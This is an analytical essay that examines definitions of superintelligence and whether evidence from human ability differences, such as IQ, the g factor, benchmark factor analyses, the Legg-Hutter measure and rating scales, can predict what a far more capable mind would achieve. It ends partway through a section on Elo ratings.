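# What "more intelligent" means in "superintelligence", and what differences between people can predict about it

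## What the word "superintelligence" claims

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost all domains of interest. A domain is a class of tasks that call on similar skills, such as chess, proof-finding or negotiation. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else therefore doesn't qualify. Most people who use the word are thinking of future computer systems.

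The definition places a superintelligence far above us in intelligence but doesn't list what it could do. Predicting what such a mind would do therefore requires other evidence, and the most readily available is what happens when one person is much more able than another. A few very able people have changed whole sciences. One might infer that if the step from an ordinary physicist to a great one brought so much, a far larger step should bring far more. Judging that argument requires knowing whom the machine is supposed to surpass, and writers on the subject have given different answers.

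### Whom the machine has to beat

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) gave an early definition that later writers still quote. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This compares the machine with one person at a time, so in each intellectual activity it must far outperform even the best person at that activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any engineer could, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

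Good also estimated the machine's value in pounds. An earlier estimate had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world as a whole at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good thought a million times that sum, a "megakeynes", might not be extravagant for an ultraintelligent machine. That comes to a hundred thousand trillion pounds. This is an early example of reasoning from a gifted person to a superhuman machine, and its weakness is that nothing known about Keynes yields the factor of a million. Good chose so large a number because he thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, though he added that its value could be positive or negative.

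The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) widened the list of activities in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among the fields. No human meets this standard if it applies to each field separately. The best physicist alive is not also the best diplomat, so a machine that only tied with the leading person in each field would already outdo every individual overall. Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. He granted that they do things no individual can, but he argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields, such as real-time conversation, they do worse than a single brain.

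The main definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* no longer mentions the best brains. As quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller 2025), it defines a superintelligence as any kind of mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that matters. But Bostrom is inconsistent about which humans the machine must beat. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks 2019) quotes another passage of the book, where the machine has to "greatly outperform the best current human minds" over a wide range of general mental tasks. The difference is considerable, because the gap between the typical person and the best one covers at least the upper half of the human range. A machine can also be better in more than one way. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* give the example of a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. Bostrom's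 division of superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms is roughly similar.

These definitions depend heavily on the words "far", "much" and "greatly", but neither Good nor Bostrom said how large a difference they meant. The philosopher David Chalmers did, in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This comparison only has a meaning if someone can say how far a person is from a mouse.

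*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets a more concrete standard. It places "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) at roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. For superintelligence, it requires a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and that is also about ten times faster. With thirty thousand experts, the system would have to do better in about a year than the experts do in 300,000 expert-years of work. It would have to do this on virtually every kind of task that people care about.

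The definition limits the experts to 2010 equipment because people perform better with better tools, so a bar based on human performance would otherwise rise as technology improves. Without that limit, the experts could even spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then give it the problem. The group also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large team of humans could add nothing to its performance, but dropped the idea, partly because that bar might be much higher still.

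Bostrom in 1998 would not count a company-sized body of experts as a superintelligence, but by the 2026 standard a superintelligence has to outperform such a body. The same system can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. A system that is clearly better than the best living person in every field, but works at human speed and exists in a single copy, is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. It might well lose to thirty thousand chemists with a decade to spend on one chemistry problem. Genewein and colleagues allow that even a system only at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two thresholds.

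Which human evidence is relevant also depends on whether the machine is compared with individuals or with organisations. Studies of ability compare individuals, so they apply fairly directly to a machine that meets Good's or Bostrom's definition. They apply much less directly to a machine that has to outperform an organisation, because an organisation's performance also depends on how it divides labour and how well it is managed.

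### Ability, the g factor and IQ

Psychologists measure ability as performance on cognitive tests. Ability in this sense is separate from knowledge, effort and influence, though all of those affect what a person gets done. The central finding is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. Charles Spearman discovered this pattern in 1904. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that John Carroll later found it in every one of the more than 400 sets of test results he re-analysed. Nobody knows what produces the g factor, the common factor that summarises the pattern, but it typically accounts for about 40% of the differences between people's scores on a varied set of tests.

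Psychologists measure how far apart two people are in standard deviations (SDs), the usual unit of spread in a population. On IQ scales the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. About one person in 44 scores 130 or higher, which is two SDs above the average, and about one in 740 scores 145 or higher, which is three. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people, so a person at 130 is not 30% more intelligent than a person at 100. What the unit could mean for a nonhuman mind is a separate problem.

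*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used four tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study: matrix reasoning, matching symbols to digits, verbal and numerical reasoning, and a timed trail-making task. Scores on any two of them correlated at between 0.30 and 0.41. The four tests' correlations with the general factor, which psychologists call loadings, were 0.55, 0.63, 0.53 and 0.79 (ignoring the minus sign on the trail-making task). The square of each loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for, and the four squares average 0.40, the familiar 40%.

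A person might score two SDs above average on one of these tests, the equivalent of 130. With a correlation of 0.35, the best guess for their score on another is 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 SDs above average, or about 110. So even among people, talent in one domain only moderately predicts talent in another. The correlations also describe differences between people, so they don't imply that a machine that excels at one test will do well on another.

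### The inference in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument from differences between people to the effects of superintelligence looks like this:

1. There is a ranking by intelligence on which every mind, human or artificial, has a place.
2. Distances on that ranking have a size that someone can measure, above the human level as well as below it.
3. Among people, more ability causes more achievement.
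4. The relation between ability and achievement continues past the ablest person.

If all four hold, a mind far above the human level would achieve far more than any human. Few writers state the argument in full, but its outline is common. Erler and Müller observe that authors typically explain superintelligence as more of the general intelligence that humans have.

With the first premise alone, we can predict who wins. If a machine ranks above every lawyer, it should beat them at the tasks the ranking covers, but we can't predict by how much or whether winning is worth much. The second premise adds margins, though only margins of ability. We could then say, for example, that a new system is twice as far above the best human as its predecessor was. Chalmers needs both premises for his mouse comparison. He assumes that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system, and grants that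 a critic might deny that such a measure exists.

Most of the human data concern the third premise. Deary and colleagues report that people with higher test scores early in life tend to get more education, perform better at work, and live longer, healthier lives. This is a correlation, but the premise requires that ability causes these outcomes. If able children did well only because they had richer parents, raising ability would not improve the outcomes. A causal relation would let us make predictions within the human range, such as what a firm would gain from a machine as able as its best engineer, at least where the machine's ability is of the same kind.

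Predictions about superintelligence itself depend on the fourth premise, which has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, more ability continues to bring more achievement beyond the level of the ablest person. That would be enough to expect a superintelligence to find more cures than the best medical researcher. In the stronger version, each added step of ability brings at least as much achievement as the one before. Any numerical forecast that extrapolates from people needs something like the stronger version, and the evidence for the third premise can't support it because the data don't extend beyond the ablest person. Genewein and colleagues warn that intuitions drawn from human intelligence often fail for advanced AI, because software can be copied, paused, sped up and moved to better hardware. They also expect a superintelligence to face hard physical and mathematical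 limits.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, asks that "more intelligent" mean the same thing when we compare two AI systems as when we compare two people; otherwise one word names two concepts. The four premises also risk using the word in two senses. Genewein and colleagues base their continuum of intelligence on the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, while the evidence for the third premise comes from IQ-type tests. If "intelligence" has one of these senses in the first premise and the other in the third, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true.

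Some claims about superintelligence don't depend on this inference. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, for example, starts from the definition: a machine that far surpasses people at designing machines will design better ones, whether or not a high IQ helps human engineers. Even if the inference from human differences fails, that argument needs a separate answer.

### How soon, and what then

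People discussing superintelligence tend to confuse the question of how soon machines pass from ordinary to exceptional human performance with the question of what a mind far above that level could do.

Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellectual attainments, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Chalmers separates the progress into two stages. Under his "extension" premise, AI goes from the average human's level to beyond the most intelligent human, and under his "amplification" premise, it goes from there to superintelligence. He regards "within decades" as a conservative allowance for each. Both premises are about what gets built and when, not what the resulting mind could then accomplish.

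Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also separated timing from consequences when they polled AI experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted in 2025, though the survey is about ten years older). They asked respondents to suppose that human-level machine intelligence existed, and to estimate how likely machines were to then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty, though the thirty-year medians for different groups of respondents ranged from 50% to 90%. They asked separately how good or bad the long-run impact on humanity would be. The forecasts are old, but the design is right, because a respondent could expect a slow transition with an enormous effect, or a fast one with a small effect.

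Evidence about people bears differently on the timing of superintelligence and on its effects. If the most and least able people are close together compared with the distance machines have already covered, a steadily improving machine should cross the human range quickly, but this leaves open what happens above that range. Evidence that small differences in ability between people bring large differences in achievement would bear on the effects of superintelligence, but not on when it will arrive.

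The first question may not have a single answer. Genewein and colleagues note that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough to count as AGI, and they expect the first true AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. So machines have passed the best people in some domains before reaching the level of the median person in others.

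## Whether all minds can be ranked by intelligence

A machine that beats the best people at some tasks and loses to the median person at others has no obvious place in a ranking of minds. This is a problem for the inference from human differences, because its first premise is that every mind has a place in such a ranking. Minds perform well or badly in particular domains, so to call one mind more intelligent than another, one has to combine the domains. One can do this by dominance, ranking a mind higher if it does at least as well in every domain and better in at least one, or by a weighted total of its performance in each domain.

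### Dominance and weighted totals

One mind dominates another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. The dominant mind ranks higher whether chess or negotiation is considered more important, because it is at least as good at both. But dominance leaves most pairs of minds unranked. If abilities in different domains were unrelated, one mind would dominate the other in half of random pairs compared on two domains, one in 8 compared on four, and one in 512 compared on ten.

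A weighted total ranks every pair, apart from ties. We give each domain a weight, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. But someone has to choose the weights. Take three imaginary systems with these scores out of 100:

| System | Mathematics | Programming | Negotiation | Reading a visual scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 85 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 80 | 85 |

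No system here dominates another. A research institute might weight the four domains at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, in the order of the table. A then scores 74.5, B 65.5 and C 55.5. A disaster-relief agency might use 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, which gives A 50.5, B 62 and C 72. Both sets of weights are reasonable, but they rank the systems in opposite orders. Equal weights leave all three within about a point of each other, so they don't settle the ranking either.

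A mind that dominates another ranks higher under any set of positive weights. When neither dominates, either can rank higher if we give enough weight to the domains where it scores better. So people who agree on two minds' scores can disagree about their ranking only when neither mind dominates.

### Why one number works fairly well for people

An IQ score also combines scores from many tests, but the choice of weights makes little difference to it because people's test scores correlate positively. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between a wide range of human tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Suppose that people's scores on four tests all correlate with each other at 0.5 and have the same spread. The institute's and the agency's weights would then produce totals that correlate at 0.92, so the two employers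 would rank job applicants in nearly the same order. If the test scores were uncorrelated, the totals would correlate at 0.67.

Real test batteries behave similarly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a study in which the general factors from separately constructed batteries correlated above 0.95.

This agreement between batteries doesn't require a single mental power behind all the tests. Krakauer separates psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause the scores to correlate. Several theories explain the correlations without such a capacity. According to sampling theory, each test draws on many small processes, and any two tests share some of them. Process overlap theory is similar. According to mutualism theory, abilities help each other grow as a child develops. If one of these theories is right, g summarises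 abilities without causing them, much as a share index summarises share prices. The correlations would depend on how human minds develop and what they are made of, and a mind with a different history need not show the same pattern of correlations.

### Whether the pattern holds for machines

Researchers can run the same statistics on language models, the AI systems that produce text, by treating each model as a test-taker and each standard AI test, or benchmark, as one part of an IQ battery. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests, including commonsense reasoning, mathematics, history and ethics. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples.

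On these tests, a single scale fits language models better than it fits people. Part of the difference comes from the tests. None of the 12 was spatial, and a narrow battery tends to produce a stronger general factor. The tests were also long, with a median of 300 questions, so chance affected the scores less than it does in human testing. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still above the human figure. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or just how much a model has absorbed.

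Most other analyses, including Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), also find one large dimension. An early exception is *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which found three factors. The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
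|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | A broad public battery (HELM) | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor: 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | First component: about half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Single factor: 75% |
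| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component: 90% |

Even in the exception, a general factor could lie behind the three factors found, which were comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling.

Benchmarks agree partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and notes that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting each benchmark's upward trend. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern remained.

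Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up. It accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on, when models that reason step by step before answering had arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. With four models there can be at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated.

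Krakauer also argues for specialisation from the fact that, once the general factor is removed, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turn negative, averaging −0.24. This pattern is almost inevitable, because the five benchmarks count nearly equally in the factor, so what is left of each model's five scores adds up to about zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary about equally must have an average correlation of about −0.25. The correlations that stay positive, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

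Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve models only by raising it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI also found a second, borderline significant dimension, which separates models that are relatively good at long computer tasks from those relatively good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models lean furthest towards long computer tasks, which Anthropic has concentrated on. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world.

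If the world is contingent, the correlations reflect the market for language models, not artificial minds in general. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. A sample with many such programs would have a much weaker general factor.

A scale for people and a scale for models would not combine into a common scale for both, because the two groups may find different things hard. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) describes an attempt to place models and nine levels of human test-taker, from average people to committees of experts, on one numerical index. Most people scored almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models did the opposite, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. Using four skill dimensions instead of one predicted held-out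 scores far better.

That result is based on little data, since only 6% of the possible scores existed, and the group had to add assumptions before its calculations gave a single answer. One assumption was that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill. The group therefore assumed an order between some levels of people, but it did not find a common order for the people and the models.

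### A total over every computable task

A ranking of all minds would need weights that don't come from the interests of one species. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such weights in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After comparing definitions from psychology, they took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π is

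Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ.

The agent π is any rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ receives the actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best agent always guesses one. If the coins are biased, a good agent detects this and changes its guess.

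V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1 so that no single environment can dominate the rest. They include only computable environments, which a computer program can simulate, because no computer could test an agent in any other kind.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although a more complicated formula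 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weight depends on the length of the program, not on how hard the environment is for an agent, so an intricate environment gets a tiny weight even if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

The measure is a weighted total over infinitely many environments, so the result depends on how the weights are set. Environments with shorter programs get larger weights, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in (technically, on the "reference machine" that runs it). In a language with a built-in command for chess, the chess environment has a very short program and therefore a large weight. Translating from one language into another adds at most a fixed number of bits, which makes little difference for many purposes, but in this formula the bits are in the exponent, so a hundred extra bits divide an environment's weight by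 about 10^30.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. For an agent that always presses the same button, they show how to construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent keeps pressing the button, but gives no more reward once the agent does anything else. Under these weights, the agent scores close to the maximum. The same is possible for any computable agent. AIXI, an idealised agent that has the highest possible score under the weights it was designed for, can score close to the minimum under different ones. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

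One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so dominance can't rank them either. Whatever an agent does, some environment rewards that behavior and punishes the alternatives.

A reference machine built to rank a button-presser highly may be contrived, and the sensible choices might roughly agree, but nobody has found a criterion that picks out the natural ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also disputes the appeal to simplicity, rejecting Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that, for any choice of weights, the most intelligent agent is the one that acts optimally by those weights, so choosing the weights in effect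 determines which agent ranks highest.

In their paper on the path to superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind use the Legg-Hutter measure to argue that intelligence forms a continuum from AGI through superintelligence to AIXI, so they say they don't need exact thresholds. They say their use of the score is "not literal", and that one could restrict the tasks to those of current and future human interest. They expect real systems to have uneven abilities compared with people, even if the score rises smoothly with computing power.

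This measure doesn't establish a single ranking of all minds. Once we fix a reference machine, every agent gets a score on one scale, but any weighted total would also do that, and a different machine would put the agents in a different order. Restricting the tasks to those that matter to humans makes the measure more relevant to us, but people must then choose the weights. Most of the DeepMind paper doesn't need the measure, however, because its working definition of superintelligence requires outperforming large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, which is close to dominance.

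### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against a single scale of intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they conclude that no number can measure it, because there are very many possible goals and environments and no principled way to sort and weight them. Equally plausible models of general intelligence will give the same system very different scores.

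Another objection is to using people as the standard for general intelligence. People do well in a narrow set of surroundings and fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. They can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A test made of tasks that people like and are good at will make their intelligence look general.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the single scale with a distinction between "familiar" and "strange" intelligence. A mind is familiar to the degree that it thinks or behaves like us, so a dog is more familiar than an octopus. Artificial intelligence is the strangest kind so far. It can be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another, and it can make mistakes that few people would make. For example, an image classifier might take a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat such a mistake only as evidence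 of a blind spot, comparable to our susceptibility to optical illusions, whereas on a single scale it would place the classifier far below us.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly went further and called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence isn't a single dimension. If it were, we could rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas from least to most intelligent, but nobody has a measure that does this. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly also predicted that no single machine will ever outperform us at everything we do, because every design involves trade-offs.

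Kelly's animal examples are good evidence against a complete ranking, and so is the failed attempt to place people and models on one index. The argument from trade-offs is weaker. A designer with fixed resources has to give up one thing to get another, but a designer with far more resources may not. A modern laptop is faster and lighter than one from 1995, and has more memory and a better screen. The lack of a single scale therefore doesn't settle whether a machine could outperform people at everything, which depends on the resources that go into it.

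### Comparing one machine with people

Bostrom defines superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds humans in "virtually all domains of interest". This compares a mind with only one species, so it doesn't require a ranking of all minds. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on Princeton CITP's technology-policy blog, explains the point with baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting and other separate skills. Every major-league center fielder is far better than the blog's author at each of these skills, and therefore vastly better at the job.

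"Smarter than humans" has a meaning even if intelligence has a thousand dimensions, because a machine that surpassed us in all of them would be smarter however we weighted them. A reader of the blog objected that we know the component skills of playing center field but not those of intelligence. Not knowing them makes superiority harder to verify, but the idea is still coherent.

Because of the word "virtually", the ranking can still depend slightly on how domains are weighted. Suppose a machine leads the best person by 20 points in most domains and trails by 50 points in a few. The person has the higher weighted total only if those few domains carry more than two sevenths (about 29%) of the weight. Someone could defend such a weighting if those domains included, say, all skilled manual work. But most disagreements about weights would no longer affect the result.

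Whether a machine passes the test also depends on how we divide tasks into domains. If we divided perception and movement into a hundred domains and everything else into ten, a machine that was brilliant at science and clumsy with objects would fail. The words "of interest" matter even more, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. A superintelligence can therefore only dominate us over some selection of tasks, which people choose. We don't dominate squirrels if finding acorns counts, but few people would conclude that we aren't more intelligent than squirrels.

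Chilson and Schwitzgebel also defend their view with a forecast. They expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from that of AI, so they think lopsided systems are much more likely than a general superintelligence. The forecast could be right, but it needs its own evidence, and examples of strange failures soon go out of date. A 2025 forum post, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, gave the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. One commenter found that a model released the day after the post could do the task. Another expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. If that happens, a graph with one axis would be accurate enough except during the transition.

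Near-dominance therefore gives the word "superintelligence" a meaning, but it doesn't establish the first premise as it stands. It ranks one kind of machine above people, but it doesn't determine the order of two machines that both qualify, since each might be better than the other at something. It also doesn't measure how much more intelligent one mind is than another, which the second premise requires.

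### Prediction and steering

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence by the work it does. They compare it to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have little in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that predicts what will happen or steers events towards some outcome does the work of intelligence. The stock market does this for share prices, and the chess program Stockfish does it on the chessboard.

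Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is essentially one good way to grade predictions. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and we score a forecaster by the probability it gave to what actually happened. An honest forecaster scores 0.68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while one that claims certainty scores 0.8, so the rule rewards overconfidence. If we use the logarithm of the probability instead, an honest forecaster scores best on average, and one that was certain and wrong gets an infinite penalty. The logarithm also gives the same total whether we ask about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or one after the other. They say that no other rule both rewards honesty and keeps the total the same.

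But a fair rule for scoring each question doesn't determine which questions to ask. Suppose one forecaster gives the true outcome a probability of 0.9 on weather questions and 0.5 on elections, while another gives it 0.6 and 0.8. With one question of each kind, the second forecaster has the better logarithmic score. With two weather questions for every election, the first one does. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of questions, which acts as a set of weights. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly point out that very good predictors with the same information will converge on the same answers, so the mix matters less as both forecasters approach perfection, but it still matters when they are far from it.

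Steering is harder to grade, because minds steer towards different ends. Suppose Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes. If they both get pineapple pizza, Bob has steered well and Alice has steered badly. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter. We can still compare two minds that want the same thing, or see which of two opponents gets its way. Neither comparison gives a general ranking, because minds can be good at different things. Yudkowsky and Soares give the examples of Stockfish, which can't forecast share prices, and the stock market, which can't play chess.

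*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another part of the supplement, treats "intelligence" as a label for something real that nobody understands well yet. Over thirty years humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none, and that difference needs a name even if nobody can define it. If a machine did science thousands of times faster than the best researchers, its effects would be enormous whatever we called it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is harmless because "intelligence" is vague. It also gives a reason to care more about skill at science and strategy than about skill with acorns, since science and strategy change the world more.

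However, the definition weakens the inference from human differences. If intelligence is the ability to bring about outcomes, then more intelligent minds achieve more almost by definition, at least when they try. That claim no longer needs support from studies of people, and those studies can't support it much, because they measured performance on tests rather than the ability to bring about outcomes.

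## Measuring how far above human a mind is

A machine that outperforms people in almost every domain ranks above them, but Chalmers's definition also requires it to be at least as far above the most capable person as that person is above a mouse. Checking whether a system qualifies requires comparing those two distances, and not every scale allows that.

### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale gives only order. We know from the finishing places in a race that the winner beat the runner-up, but not whether by a second or a minute. We could relabel first, second and third place as 1, 10 and 500 without losing any information.

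On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. Warming a litre of water from 10°C to 20°C takes about as much heat as warming it from 60°C to 70°C. But the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention, so water at 20°C isn't twice as hot as water at 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68° and 50°, which have a different ratio.

A ratio scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero. If one plank is twice as long as another in metres, it is also twice as long in feet.

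"More intelligent than any human" needs only an ordinal scale. "Twice as far above the best human as last year's model" needs an interval scale, and "twice as intelligent" needs a ratio scale. Doubling a length has a concrete meaning, because two one-metre planks laid end to end measure two metres. Nobody knows of a similar operation for intelligence, and two people with an IQ of 100 who work together don't become a person with an IQ of 200.

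Chalmers's mouse comparison requires slightly less than an interval scale, because we only have to know which of two gaps is larger. People can often judge this without a unit. Most would agree, for example, that a mouse is further from a physicist in intelligence than one physicist is from another. But that judgement relies on knowing the minds at both ends of each gap, and nobody has observed a superintelligent mind.

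### IQ points run out of people

IQ was originally a ratio. Testers divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old scored 200. This doesn't work for adults, because a forty-year-old who performs like a typical eighty-year-old is not twice as intelligent as a typical forty-year-old.

Modern tests instead score people by rank. The publisher gives the test to a sample of people, ranks their results, and assigns scores that form a bell curve around 100.

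| IQ | SDs above average | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 210 | 7.3 | 1 in 9 trillion |

The steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are equal in IQ points only because the test's publisher chose to fit scores to a bell curve. If we reported the percentage of people each test-taker outscores, the first step would be 34 percentage points and the second about 2. If we reported how rare each score is, the second step would be far larger than the first. All three scales put people in the same order, and the test results give us no reason to prefer one scale's spacing over the others.

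The table also shows where the scale ends. About eight billion people are alive, so a score of 195 describes the highest-ranking person among them. A score of 210 would describe one person in nine trillion, but only a little over 100 billion people have ever lived. Real tests have much lower top scores. The widely used Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, in its fourth edition, has a top score of 160, and its publisher set the scores using a sample of 2,200 people. A sample that size would usually contain nobody at 160, so even that score depends on the assumption that the bell curve continues beyond the data.

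In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, and concludes that we would have no idea what it could do. As a rank, that score means one person in 10^38,980, a population that could never exist. No test could produce the score, since a machine that answered every question correctly would get only the top mark. Bostrom adds that the AI might have a collection of special tricks for intelligence-test questions and less general intelligence than an ordinary adult, since a machine's abilities need not correlate as people's do.

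In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014), Stephen Hsu, a physicist who works on the genetics of intelligence, argued that thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on cognitive ability, and that a person with the favourable version of every one might be about 100 standard deviations above average. That would be an IQ of about 1,600.

The figure of 100 SDs comes from treating the 10,000 variants as coin tosses, with heads standing for a favourable variant. On average 5,000 land heads, with an SD of 50, so 10,000 heads would be 100 SDs above the average. The figure is valid as a count of favourable variants, but it measures ability only if each extra variant keeps adding the same amount. Researchers can check that only among people who exist, all of whom are within about six or seven SDs of the average.

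Height also depends on thousands of variants, and it has a ratio scale, so we can see what the same arithmetic implies. The SD among men is about 7 centimetres, so a man 100 SDs above average would be almost nine metres tall and unable to stand up. The IQ projection looks less absurd only because nobody knows what an IQ of 1,600 would look like. Hsu granted that IQ scores may have no meaning in this range. He made only the weaker claim, about order, that such a person would be far more able than anyone who has ever lived.

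### Elo ratings measure the odds of winning

Chess players have a scale with a much clearer unit. Under the system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed, a player with rating R_A who meets a player with rating R_B has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. After each game, both ratings move in proportion to the surprise. If a player rated 2400 loses to one rated 2000, and the adjustment factor is 20, the favourite drops about 18 points. A win would have brought fewer than two.

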